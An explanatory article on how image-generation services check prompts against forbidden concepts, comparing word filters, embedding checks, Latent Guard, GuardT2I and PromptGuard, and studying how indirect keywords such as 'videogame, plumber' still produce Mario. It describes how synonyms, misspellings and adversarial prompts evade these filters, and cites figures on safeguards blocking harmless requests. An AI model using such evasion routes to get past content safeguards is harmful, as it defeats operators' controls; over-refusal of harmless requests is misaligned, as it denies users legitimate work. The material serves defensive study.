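# How image generators check prompts against forbidden concepts and rewrite them to avoid copyrighted characters

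## How a prompt becomes an image, and where it can be stopped

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most people use these programs through online services. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people were making 4 billion new images a week across its products. Many of the companies that run such services try to block sexual or gory images. They also try to block copyrighted characters such as Nintendo's Mario, partly because film studios have sued image companies.

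A company's options for keeping Mario out of its images depend on how its generator turns a prompt into a picture. A text encoder first turns a prompt such as "Mario riding a bicycle" into numbers. An image model, usually a diffusion model, then turns random noise into a picture, guided by those numbers.

### From words to numbers

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an embedding for each, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. No single number means much to a human reader, but training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The embedding of "plumber in a red cap" should therefore be closer to that of "Mario" than the embedding of "suspension bridge" is.

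The encoders have grown much larger. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open model, used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. According to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training an image model with limited data, CLIP works poorly on complicated sentences, so later models added T5, a Google language model that handles phrases like "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" better. FLUX.1 uses both, with T5 supplying an embedding for each of up to 512 tokens, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025). Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *GRAN-TED* that the field has since converged on large language models as encoders. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared CLIP, with about 354 million parameters, T5, with 4.7 billion, and language models with 7 to 9 billion.

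To compare two embeddings, researchers mostly use cosine similarity. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, write it as

$$s(a,b) = \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\|v_a\|\,\|v_b\|}$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides out the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts. With toy embeddings of two entries each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, which is nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The same formula works for pictures, since CLIP produces embeddings for those too.

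There is a catch. Cosine similarity compares one list with one other list, and a prompt yields a list per token. The usual fix is to average them:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} e_i$$

for a prompt of $L$ tokens with embeddings $e_i$. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, average in this way to get one embedding for a character's name. But the image model itself does not use the average. As Li and colleagues stress, current diffusion models take in the full sequence of token embeddings. A check that runs on the average therefore works from a blurrier version of the prompt than the image model gets. In "Mario riding a bicycle" the name makes up a fair share of the average, but in a sixty-word scene description it could come close to vanishing while the image model still draws Mario perfectly well.

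### From noise to picture

The design behind most open image models goes back to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained a network that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can restore the picture from it. If the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128, which is far cheaper to work on. Then they added random noise to the latents of captioned pictures and trained a second network to predict that noise. The training minimises

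$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau_\theta(y)$ its embeddings, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction of that noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step. A decoder then turns the cleaned latent into pixels in a single pass.

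The prompt enters through a mechanism known as cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ comes from the half-finished picture, $K$ and $V$ come from the token embeddings, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each region of the picture gets a set of weights over the tokens and takes in a weighted blend of their content. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) maps these weights word by word for a picture of a bear and a bird, using Google's Imagen model. In our example, the embedding of "Mario" would mostly shape the region where the rider sits, and "bicycle" the region with the wheels. This happens at every step, so a service has many chances to interfere.

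The subject also becomes visible early. Many recent models use a variant called flow matching, which treats each stage of the drawing as a mixture of noise $x_0$ and finished latent $x_1$:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

The network predicts the direction of travel, $v = x_1 - x_0$, so anyone running the model can estimate the endpoint as $x_1 \approx x_t + (1-t)\,v$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *InGuard*, a study from Alibaba, for a prompt that put SpongeBob SquarePants at an old beige computer. The model, Z-Image-Turbo, needs nine steps. By the third or fourth, the extrapolated picture showed a recognisable scene, although the latent itself was still visibly noisy.

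Some commercial models do not follow this plan, or at least not openly. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters that uses flow matching. But OpenAI built image generation directly into its GPT-4o language model in March 2025, according to the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). In a system like that, it is harder for outsiders to tell where the text encoder ends and the image model begins.

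### Where a service can step in

The typed prompt is the earliest place to stop an image, and checking it takes the least computation. A service can refuse the prompt, so the user gets no picture, or rewrite it, for example as "a cheerful cartoon plumber riding a bicycle", before the image model receives anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that first checks each request against the company's policies, and a second model that checks text and uploaded images once they reach the image system. The card reports test results for sexual content, hate, violence and several other categories, but none for copyrighted characters, so it doesn't show how well these checks stop images of Mario.

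A service can next check the prompt's embedding, either by measuring its similarity to the embeddings of a forbidden list or by using a small classifier trained on embeddings. Wang and colleagues trained such a classifier for five characters (Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob). It reused the embeddings that the image model needs anyway, and it assigned the right character label to between 98.2% and 98.8% of prompts, depending on the image model. Two separate text classifiers were right for 97.2% and 96.1% of prompts. The gain is small, and the task was easy because the prompts about the five characters mentioned them directly.

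A system can also change the request in the embedding, without changing the prompt's wording. Wang and colleagues subtract the part of each suspicious token's embedding that points towards a forbidden concept, such as "SpongeBob SquarePants". Across five image models, this produced a safe picture for 30% to 68% of the flagged prompts that had produced an unsafe one. The figures combine characters with nudity and gore, but they are too low to justify relying on this method alone.

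During the drawing, a service can steer the picture away from the character at each step, most commonly with a negative prompt that lists what to avoid. It can also check the extrapolated picture and stop drawing if it fails the check. Wang and colleagues placed such a check roughly halfway through and saved 50% to 55.6% of the drawing steps on the requests it stopped. The check's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was at most 1.71 percentage points below that of a check on finished images.

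The last check examines the finished image, after the service has already used the computing power to generate it. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the user's wording. If Mario is in the picture, the check may detect him whatever the prompt said. OpenAI and Microsoft both run this kind of check.

The last place to intervene is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Erasing a character means changing the weights so that the model no longer draws it, whatever the prompt. A company does this before any user enters a prompt, and only someone who has the weights can do it. Wang and colleagues point to two drawbacks, the extra training and the damage to harmless concepts that are close in meaning to the erased one.

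### Why a character is harder to block than a copied picture

Some copyright research on image models is about memorisation, where a model reproduces a particular training image almost exactly. Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates from the training data, because a model is more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times. They can also compare each output with the training images and discard near-copies.

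Both remedies need an original image, and a picture of "Mario riding a bicycle" may not have one. A model may have learned from thousands of different pictures of Mario running, jumping and driving, with no duplicates among them. The picture it then draws can match nothing in the training data and still be unmistakably Mario. He and colleagues argue that characters are like general concepts, which appear in many poses, sizes and variations, so methods for near-verbatim copying are hard to apply to them. They don't test this argument, but it is difficult to see how a search for near-copies would get around the problem. The prompt doesn't have to name Mario either, since "videogame, plumber" consistently produced him in their tests.

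It is also unclear what a filter should look for. Chiba-Okabe and Su consider the prompt "a mustachioed character". Most of the resulting figures will have little in common with Mario beyond the moustache. Mario is distinguished by the combination of a red cap with his initial, red shirt, blue overalls, large round blue eyes and short stature. Banning each of these features separately would block a huge number of innocent pictures, while banning only his name would miss the combination.

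Wang and colleagues built this difficulty into their test prompts. A system has to catch SpongeBob but allow his friend Patrick Star, and catch Doraemon but allow "a round blue robot animal without ears". These are one benchmark's rules, and a rights holder might well draw the line elsewhere.

Tests of character removal therefore check whether someone would recognise the character, rather than whether the picture matches an original. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) covers ten characters, including Mickey Mouse and Pikachu, each in a full-body shot, sitting on a chair and standing on grassland. It uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check whether each image depicts the named character. These three templates represent only a small part of what users ask for.

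### Keeping the character out and the user happy

Blocking Mario completely would be easy if nothing else mattered. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a service answers every prompt with random noise. This would infringe nobody's copyright but would be useless to the user. A service therefore aims both to keep the character out and to give users something close to what they wanted, and improving the first often worsens the second.

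OpenAI's figures from March 2025 illustrate how an added safeguard can block more harmless requests, although they concern harmful images in general, not copyrighted characters. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model to its other safeguards, its safety score rose from 0.955 to 0.971, but its score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856, a loss about five times as large as the gain.

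Wang and colleagues compared a conventional pair of checks, one on the prompt and one on the finished image, with their own system, which checks the embeddings and the half-finished image. Both produced safe results for roughly 98% of requests. The conventional pair blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests, while the new system blocked or visibly altered 2.6% to 4.5%. The two systems ran at different thresholds, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, the results suggest that a service can block fewer harmless requests without letting more unsafe images through.

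Researchers have also not agreed on how to measure "close to what they wanted". He et al. check whether the image still shows the general type of character, such as a cartoon mouse in place of Mickey Mouse. Wang et al. count a removal as successful if the forbidden content is gone, even if the rest of the scene has changed. Under either measure, an image of a plumber could pass even if the bicycle the user asked for is missing.

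## Comparing a prompt with a list of forbidden concepts

Many prompt checks compare each incoming prompt with a list of concepts the company does not want drawn, such as "Mario", "Elsa" and "beheading". The simplest programs look for the listed words. Later ones measure how close the prompt's embedding is to each entry's, and some use a small network trained to improve that comparison. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on sexual, violent and hateful content, so the results apply only partly to copyrighted characters.

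### Matching the words

A word filter searches the prompt for every entry on the list and blocks the prompt if it finds one. This takes almost no computing power, a company can add a new name in seconds, and it is always clear why the filter blocked a prompt. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) states that the commercial image services Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appear to use such lists.

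Matching words can block harmless prompts and miss ones that describe a forbidden character. A filter for "Mario" blocks a request for a portrait of the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa. If it searches for the letters rather than the whole word, it also blocks "marionette". It misses "Nintendo's plumber", the misspelling "Maroi" and the name in Japanese script unless the list includes them. *InGuard* keeps both an English and a Chinese name for each of its five characters. People can also get past a filter with adversarial prompts, which hide a forbidden concept from the filter but still lead the image model to draw it.

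Liu and colleagues built a dataset called CoPro ("Concepts and Prompts") to measure how much a word filter misses. It has 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts, most of which were generated by the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Some of the unsafe prompts contain the listed word, some use a synonym, and some have adversarial text in its place. Each test mixes unsafe and harmless prompts roughly equally, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The word filter classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained the listed word, 54.9% when they used synonyms, and 58.7% when they used adversarial text.

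Even 80.5% is lower than one might expect, because the instructions to Mixtral required every unsafe prompt to contain the exact word. If the filter caught all of those, it must have blocked about 39% of the harmless prompts by mistake. Liu and colleagues searched for strings of letters rather than whole words, so the "marionette" problem may explain some of these mistakes.

### Comparing ready-made embeddings

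An embedding check should handle synonyms better, since their embeddings are similar. The program computes an embedding for each entry on the list once and stores it. When a prompt arrives, it computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and each stored one, and blocks the prompt if any similarity exceeds a threshold.

Suppose embeddings had three entries instead of hundreds. Let the forbidden concept be $c = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and let two prompts have the embeddings $A = (\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ and $B = (\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. All three have length 1, so the bottom of the cosine fraction is 1 and only the top matters:

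$$s(c,A) = 0.6\cdot\tfrac13 + 0.8\cdot\tfrac23 + 0\cdot\tfrac23 \approx 0.73$$

$$s(c,B) = 0.6\cdot\tfrac23 + 0.8\cdot\tfrac13 + 0\cdot\tfrac23 \approx 0.67$$

A threshold of 0.7 blocks A and passes B. At 0.75 both prompts pass, and at 0.65 the check blocks both.

The best threshold depends on what the prompts mean. If A is "Mario riding a bicycle" and B is "a plumber fixing a tap", any threshold between 0.67 and 0.73 gets both right. But if A is the plumber prompt and B is a description that makes the model draw Mario, a threshold of 0.7 blocks the plumber prompt and allows the Mario description. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 blocks both, and raising it to 0.75 allows both. No threshold gets both right, because the harmless prompt has the higher similarity. To fix that, the company needs embeddings that give the Mario description a higher similarity than the plumber prompt.

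Researchers measure the quality of this ordering with the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the threshold.

By this measure, ready-made embeddings do badly. Liu and colleagues tested CLIPScore and BERTScore. CLIPScore compares embeddings from CLIP, while BERTScore uses embeddings from Google's BERT language model and matches each token in one text with its closest counterpart in the other. When the unsafe prompts contained the listed word, the AUC was 0.697 for CLIPScore and 0.783 for BERTScore. With synonyms, both fell to about 0.59, and with adversarial text, they fell to 0.504 and 0.481. On another set, which combined handwritten unsafe prompts with ordinary photo captions, CLIPScore had an AUC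 of 0.299, meaning that the harmless captions usually scored closer to the forbidden concepts than the unsafe prompts did.

The rest of the prompt is the likely cause. "A man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" share most of their words, and those shared words also affect the embedding. Averaging the token embeddings makes this worse in long prompts. As a rough calculation, suppose one token's embedding points exactly along the forbidden concept, and all the others are at right angles to it and to each other. The average of $n$ such embeddings has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the concept, which is 0.5 for the four words of "Mario riding a bicycle" but only 0.13 for a sixty-word scene. Real encoders mix information between tokens, so similarity should fall less steeply, but a threshold that suits short prompts may well miss Mario in long ones.

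### Latent Guard: training the comparison

Latent Guard keeps the list and the threshold but replaces the ready-made similarity with one trained for this task.

The training data are pairs of prompts. For a concept such as "murder", Mixtral writes prompts of up to 20 words that contain it, then rewrites each one without the harmful part, so that "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". The two prompts in a pair share a subject and much of their wording, so they differ mainly in the concept.

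Latent Guard passes both the concept and the prompt through the image model's own text encoder, which stays unchanged. A small trainable layer on top of the encoder uses the same cross-attention formula as the image model, except that $Q$ comes from the concept's tokens instead of the picture. $K$ and $V$ still come from the prompt's tokens, and $d$ is 128. The layer runs 16 of these operations in parallel and combines the results. If the concept is "murder", the layer should learn to give "murdered" a large weight and "a", "man" and "gets" small ones, whereas a plain average would weight every token equally. The layer's output, $h_p$, is an embedding of the prompt that differs for each concept on the list. A simpler layer turns the concept's own embedding into $h_c$.

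Training then pulls matching pairs together and pushes everything else apart, using a contrastive loss. For one concept, its usual form is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{h_c\cdot h_u/\tau}}{e^{h_c\cdot h_u/\tau} + \sum_n e^{h_c\cdot h_n/\tau}}$$

where $h_u$ is the embedding of the unsafe prompt that contains the concept, and $\tau$ is a constant. The $h_n$ are the embeddings that should end up far from the concept. They include the prompt's harmless twin, unsafe prompts about other concepts, and the harmless twins of those prompts. To see what the twin does, take $\tau = 0.1$ and suppose the concept has a similarity of 0.9 with its unsafe prompt, 0.5 with the harmless twin and 0.1 with one other prompt. The loss is then about 0.02. If the twin's similarity were also 0.9, the loss would be about 0.69, and training would push the twin away.

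Only the added layer changes during training. It has 1.3 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained it in about half an hour on a single graphics card.

Once the layer is in use, the decision rule is the same as before, except that Liu and colleagues write it with cosine distance. Latent Guard blocks a prompt if

$$D_{\cos}(h_c, h_p) < \gamma$$

for at least one concept $c$ on the list. In the example above, a similarity threshold of 0.7 corresponds to $\gamma = 0.3$. Prompt A, at a distance of 0.27, is too close, while B, at 0.33, passes.

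To add a concept, a company only has to compute its $h_c$ and store it. Liu and colleagues give the example of adding a new US president's name after an election. A classifier that simply labels prompts as safe or unsafe would have to be retrained to cover the new name.

Longer lists are more likely to block harmless prompts, though, because each entry could wrongly match one. If every entry wrongly matched just 0.1% of harmless prompts, and these errors were independent, a list of 578 entries would block 44% of them. In practice the errors would overlap, so the total would be smaller. But adding an entry can never unblock a prompt, so a company that lists thousands of characters will probably need a stricter threshold for a match than one that lists ten.

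### How well Latent Guard works

Liu and colleagues trained Latent Guard on 578 of CoPro's concepts and kept the other 145 for testing. The table shows the share of prompts that each method classified correctly, first for the training concepts and then for the new ones.

| Method | Listed word present | Synonym | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.805 / 0.895 | 0.549 / 0.482 | 0.587 / 0.494 |
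| CLIPScore | 0.628 / 0.672 | 0.557 / 0.572 | 0.504 / 0.533 |
| BERTScore | 0.632 / 0.739 | 0.549 / 0.594 | 0.509 / 0.512 |
| Language model | 0.747 / 0.746 | 0.764 / 0.757 | 0.867 / 0.862 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 / 0.867 | 0.828 / 0.824 | 0.829 / 0.819 |

Latent Guard is the only method above 0.8 in every column, and it does almost as well on new concepts as on the ones it was trained on. Word matching still beats it on new concepts when the prompt contains the listed word. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking prompts against a word list first, then running Latent Guard on the prompts that pass.

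The language model did better on adversarial text. It was WizardLM-7B, a small open model that judged whether a prompt was harmful in general, without seeing the list. Image services can now use far stronger language models, so its scores don't show how well such a check could work today. Latent Guard was much faster. It took about 1 millisecond to compare a prompt with all 578 concepts, while the language model took 383 milliseconds per prompt. In the slowest set-up, with lists of up to 3,000 concepts, Latent Guard took around 35 milliseconds.

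Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the harmless twins and the other safe prompts in training, the AUC for synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, barely above that of ready-made embeddings. The AUC for prompts containing the listed word fell much less, from 0.985 to 0.922. Apparently a network that never sees harmless twins learns to recognise the word more than the idea. Replacing the cross-attention mattered less, lowering the AUC for adversarial text from 0.908 to 0.818 but hardly affecting synonyms. But CoPro's captions have at most 20 words, so these tests don't show whether cross-attention helps with the long prompts in which an average would lose the concept.

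Latent Guard was less accurate on prompts from other sources, correctly classifying 79.4% of the Unsafe Diffusion set and 70.1% of the handwritten prompts and photo captions on which CLIPScore had failed. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately on each dataset. They did the same for the other methods that use a threshold, and Latent Guard was still more accurate. It also outperformed an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture and training prompts, which scored 73.7% and 65.4%.

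They then generated images from the Unsafe Diffusion prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Automatic detectors flagged 47.1% of the images without a filter and 2.9% with Latent Guard. But blocked prompts counted as blank images, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 0%.

Some of CoPro's labels are also questionable. One prompt in the synonym test describes a girl who "proudly displays her wounds from falling off her bike". CoPro labels it unsafe because "scars" is on the list, although few services would want to block it. When Liu and colleagues generated images from the test's unsafe prompts containing listed words, the detectors flagged only 23% of the images. Liu and colleagues point out that the detectors may have missed some, but the labels seem to depend more on the words in a prompt than on the picture it produces. A real service might therefore count some of Latent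 Guard's correct answers on CoPro as false alarms.

### Changing the list

The list can change without retraining, but it has to be thorough. Accuracy on the Unsafe Diffusion set fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with half of its entries and 54.8% with a tenth.

On CoPro, when the listed word was present, cutting the list to a tenth lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 62.0% for the 145 new concepts, but only from 86.8% to 81.0% for the 578 training concepts. The remaining 58 or so training concepts evidently still caught many prompts about the deleted ones. Some of the deleted concepts probably had close relatives on the shorter list. The trained layer may also have learned what harmful prompts have in common. Liu and colleagues found that safe and unsafe prompts formed separate groups in Latent Guard's embeddings, although the training only matched prompts with concepts.

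This spillover is mostly welcome for harmful content, but it could be a nuisance for characters. A company that gets a licence for Elsa and takes her off the list wants prompts about her to pass, even if Snow White is still on it.

CoPro doesn't show how likely that is, because its concepts are harmful content such as hate and violence, not characters. This also matters for its results on new concepts, since a harmful concept absent from training may still resemble those that were present. Mario has no such general quality to separate him from a character the service is allowed to draw. His name also has no real synonyms. "Killing" can replace "murder", but the alternatives to "Mario" are mostly descriptions, which may also fit other figures.

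The training method could be adapted to copyrighted characters. A language model could write "Mario riding a bicycle" and pair it with "a postman riding a bicycle", or with a closer match such as "a moustached man in a red cap riding a bicycle". Liu and colleagues did not try this, and it isn't obvious whether the last prompt should count as forbidden.

### GuardT2I: turning the embedding back into text

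In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) translate the prompt's embedding back into ordinary text and check that text. They reason that the image model works from the embedding, which may carry a clear meaning even when the prompt looks like nonsense to a person. The translation should reveal that meaning.

The translator is a language model with extra cross-attention layers that take in the embedding. Yang and colleagues trained it to reproduce 10 million image captions from their embeddings. They left harmful captions in the data so that the translator would learn their vocabulary. They didn't need adversarial prompts or labels.

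GuardT2I then makes two checks. It searches the translation for 25 forbidden words, and it measures how similar the translation is to the original prompt. In this second check, a low similarity is the warning sign because it means that the embedding and the typed words disagree. The translation of an ordinary prompt should nearly match the original. The translation of "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" was identical to the prompt and scored 1.00. The translation of a prompt about the view from a porch contained repeated phrases but still scored 0.90. The adversarial prompts that Yang and colleagues show as examples scored between 0.01 and 0.37.

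In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, GuardT2I had an average AUC of 0.968 across six sets of adversarial prompts, compared with 0.915 for OpenAI's moderation service. Most of this performance came from the similarity check, which averaged 0.946 alone on the four sets where Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately. The word list averaged 0.597 alone, and the two together averaged 0.956. The whole procedure took 0.059 seconds and could run while the image model generated the picture, which took almost 18 seconds. False alarms were a bigger problem than speed. With the threshold set to catch 95% of adversarial prompts, GuardT2I flagged 19.3% of harmless prompts on average, and 41.7% in the worst case.

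The similarity check would do little to stop prompts for Mario. "Mario riding a bicycle" should translate back into nearly the same text and pass, so only the word list could block it. Yang and colleagues report this kind of failure, in which GuardT2I passed a prompt for a fake news picture of Donald Trump, and they suggest adding his name to the list. A list of characters could work the same way, and it might even catch a description of Mario if the translator turned it into his name, but they did not test this. Rare terms also caused false alarms in their tests, and the names of minor characters could well do the same.

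### PromptGuard: adding to the prompt instead of checking it

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the same few trained embeddings to the end of every prompt, harmless or not, before the image model generates the image. It uses no threshold, searches no list and refuses no prompts.

They trained one embedding for each of four categories: sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. The training data included unsafe images, each paired with an edited, safe version. Training adjusts the added embedding so that, for an unsafe prompt, the image model's noise predictions move towards those for the safe version and away from those for the unsafe original. The image model's weights stay the same.

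On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of unsafe images fell from 39.2% to 5.8%. Political content was the worst category, with 12.2% of images still unsafe. Generating an image took 1.39 seconds instead of 1.38. Images for harmless prompts matched the text slightly less well, with a standard score for this match falling from 26.52 to 25.96.

To cover a new category, the method appends another embedding. When Yuan and colleagues tested self-harm prompts, the original four embeddings reduced the share of unsafe images from 44.5% to 14.5%, and a fifth reduced it to 10.3%. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, including the user's prompt, so a list of a hundred characters would not fit if each needed its own embedding.

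### Later tests and newer text encoders

In tests by other researchers, Latent Guard and GuardT2I did much worse than in their original papers. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, ran both on ViSU, a dataset that pairs harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones. Latent Guard caught 52% of the harmful prompts, and 79% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, a weak result for a method trained on similar pairs. GuardT2I caught 77%, but only 48% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. If the set is evenly split, as the pairing suggests, GuardT2I flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

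On ordinary photo captions from the COCO dataset, Latent Guard wrongly flagged 16% and GuardT2I 23%. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that GuardT2I blocked 48% of COCO captions and 73% of captions from another collection. GuardT2I still missed 26% of the sexual prompts in one test set and 31% of the prompts on other unsafe themes. The two papers probably used different thresholds, which could explain the gap between 23% and 48%. Either rate would be hard to accept in a service for the general public.

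Each paper also introduces a rival method, trained on prompts from some of the same collections the paper used for testing. Latent Guard's results also depend heavily on its list of forbidden concepts, so a longer or better-chosen list might have caught more. But the COCO captions were new to the rival methods too, and they wrongly flagged only about 1% of the captions or fewer. It seems safe to conclude that the original papers made both methods look better than they are on unfamiliar prompts.

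The evidence on newer text encoders is thinner. Liu and colleagues retrained Latent Guard for OpenCLIP ViT-H, the larger encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Accuracy on synonyms fell from 82.8% to 80.1% for the training concepts and from 82.4% to 77.9% for new ones. The loss was modest, but OpenCLIP is closely related to CLIP. *SafeGuider* tested GuardT2I only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model than the one GuardT2I was designed for.

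*SafeGuider* also tested its method on a newer encoder, the T5 model in FLUX.1. The method is a small classifier that reads only the embedding of the end-of-prompt token, which gathers information from all the other tokens. After retraining, it let through 6.4% of sexual prompts from a handwritten set, compared with 5.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The classifier in *InGuard* also works with the encoders of recent models. So embedding checks can still work when the encoder changes, at least with retraining. But both classifiers have fixed categories, so a company that wanted to add a character would have to collect new prompts and train again.

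## Recognising a character that the prompt does not name

The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produces Mario, as He and colleagues found in 2024, even though it contains no name for a filter to find. They use the term "indirect anchors" for words that make an image model draw a character without naming it. A company can't reasonably put "plumber" on its forbidden list, so it needs another way to recognise prompts that are likely to produce Mario. How hard this is depends on how many such prompts there are and how closely they resemble harmless ones.

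### The CopyCat tests

He and colleagues built a set of tests called CopyCat around 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Mario, Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy. For each character $C$ on their list $D$, they generate an image $I_C$ and compute two scores over the whole list:

$$\text{DETECT} = \sum_{C \in D} d(C, I_C) \qquad\qquad \text{CONS} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{C \in D} c(s(C), I_C)$$

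Here $d$ is 1 if the character is recognisable in the image and 0 if not, so DETECT is the number of characters that appeared, from 0 to 50. $s(C)$ is the general thing the user expects to see, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. To get $c$, He and colleagues ask a model that can answer questions about images whether the image shows a cartoon mouse, and take the probability it assigns to "yes". CONS is the average of these probabilities.

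A good safeguard lowers DETECT and keeps CONS high. If a user asks for Mickey Mouse and gets some other cartoon mouse, $d$ is 0 and $c$ is high. If the user gets a suspension bridge, both are low. CONS varies less than its scale suggests. On Playground v2.5, the open model used for most of the tests, it was 0.74 when the prompts were the characters' names. When He and colleagues replaced three letters in each name at random, CONS was still 0.33, even though only one of the copyrighted characters was recognisable.

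People can't check every image, so He and colleagues use GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to set $d$ to 1 or 0. They ask it "Do you detect any copyrighted character in this image?" and have it name the character. To test its reliability, six of them labelled 200 images by hand, and GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5%.

Two judges who guess will also agree on some images, so He and colleagues report Cohen's kappa as well:

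$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.65. With $p_o = 0.825$, this implies that chance alone would have given about 50%, so GPT-4V got roughly two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Agreement between the human judges was slightly higher.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. It fell to 69% when the question named the character to look for, presumably because the name suggested the answer. When the question didn't include a name, accuracy was 80% on 50 characters outside the main list.

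GPT-4V is therefore wrong about roughly one image in six. Some of these errors will cancel out when the results for 50 characters are added up, but a difference of two or three characters between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Finding indirect anchors

To find indirect anchors, He and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 keywords for each character. They then ranked the keywords in two main ways.

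One method ranks keywords by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and that of the character's name, all taken from the image model's own text encoder. This assumes that a word whose embedding is close to Mario's will push the image model towards Mario. The same method can rank full descriptions.

The other ranking counts how often the keyword and the name occur together in a large collection of texts. If $T$ is the collection, the score of a keyword $w$ is

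$$n(C, w) = |\{t \in T : C \text{ and } w \text{ both occur in } t\}|$$

He and colleagues tried this with the captions of LAION-2B, a public collection of over two billion captioned pictures, and with three collections of ordinary text. Common words rank high in a raw count, so "red" could outrank "plumber" for Mario because captions often mention colours. Limiting the count to GPT-4's 50 candidates reduces this problem, since they all already relate to the character.

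The LAION captions were usually a better guide than either the text-only collections or asking a language model directly for the most relevant keywords.

### How often an unnamed character appears

Playground v2.5 generated about 60% of the 50 characters when prompted with their names, and about 48% when prompted with descriptions of about 60 words. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, with instructions to say what each character looks like without naming it. The table shows the average number of characters recognised in a further set of runs, along with the results for misspelled names.

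| Prompt | Characters recognised, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 |
| 50 keywords | 29.7 |
| 20 keywords | 28.0 |
| 10 keywords | 14.0 |
| 5 keywords ranked by LAION captions | 19.7 |
| 60-word description | 21.0 |
| Name with one letter replaced | 8 |
| Name with three letters replaced | 1 |

The model drew nearly as many characters from five well-chosen keywords as from a full description, and more than from ten keywords from a more general selection. With all 50 keywords, it drew about as many as from the characters' names, so the name is hardly necessary if the prompt contains enough of the right words.

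The 60% for names is also a rough ceiling, because the model draws the other characters badly or GPT-4V fails to recognise them. The 24 characters generated from descriptions are about four-fifths of the 30 or so that Playground can draw recognisably.

Some descriptions of a character are also more likely than others to produce it. He and colleagues generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by embedding similarity to the character's name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters (26 according to the paper's appendix), and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16. Embedding similarity therefore predicts which descriptions are risky, but not very well, since even the bottom-ranked descriptions produced about a third of the characters.

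Word filters tend to miss misspelled names, but this matters little with Playground, which usually fails to draw the character from a misspelling. Newer systems may succeed more often, because their text encoders are large language models, which probably handle typing errors better.

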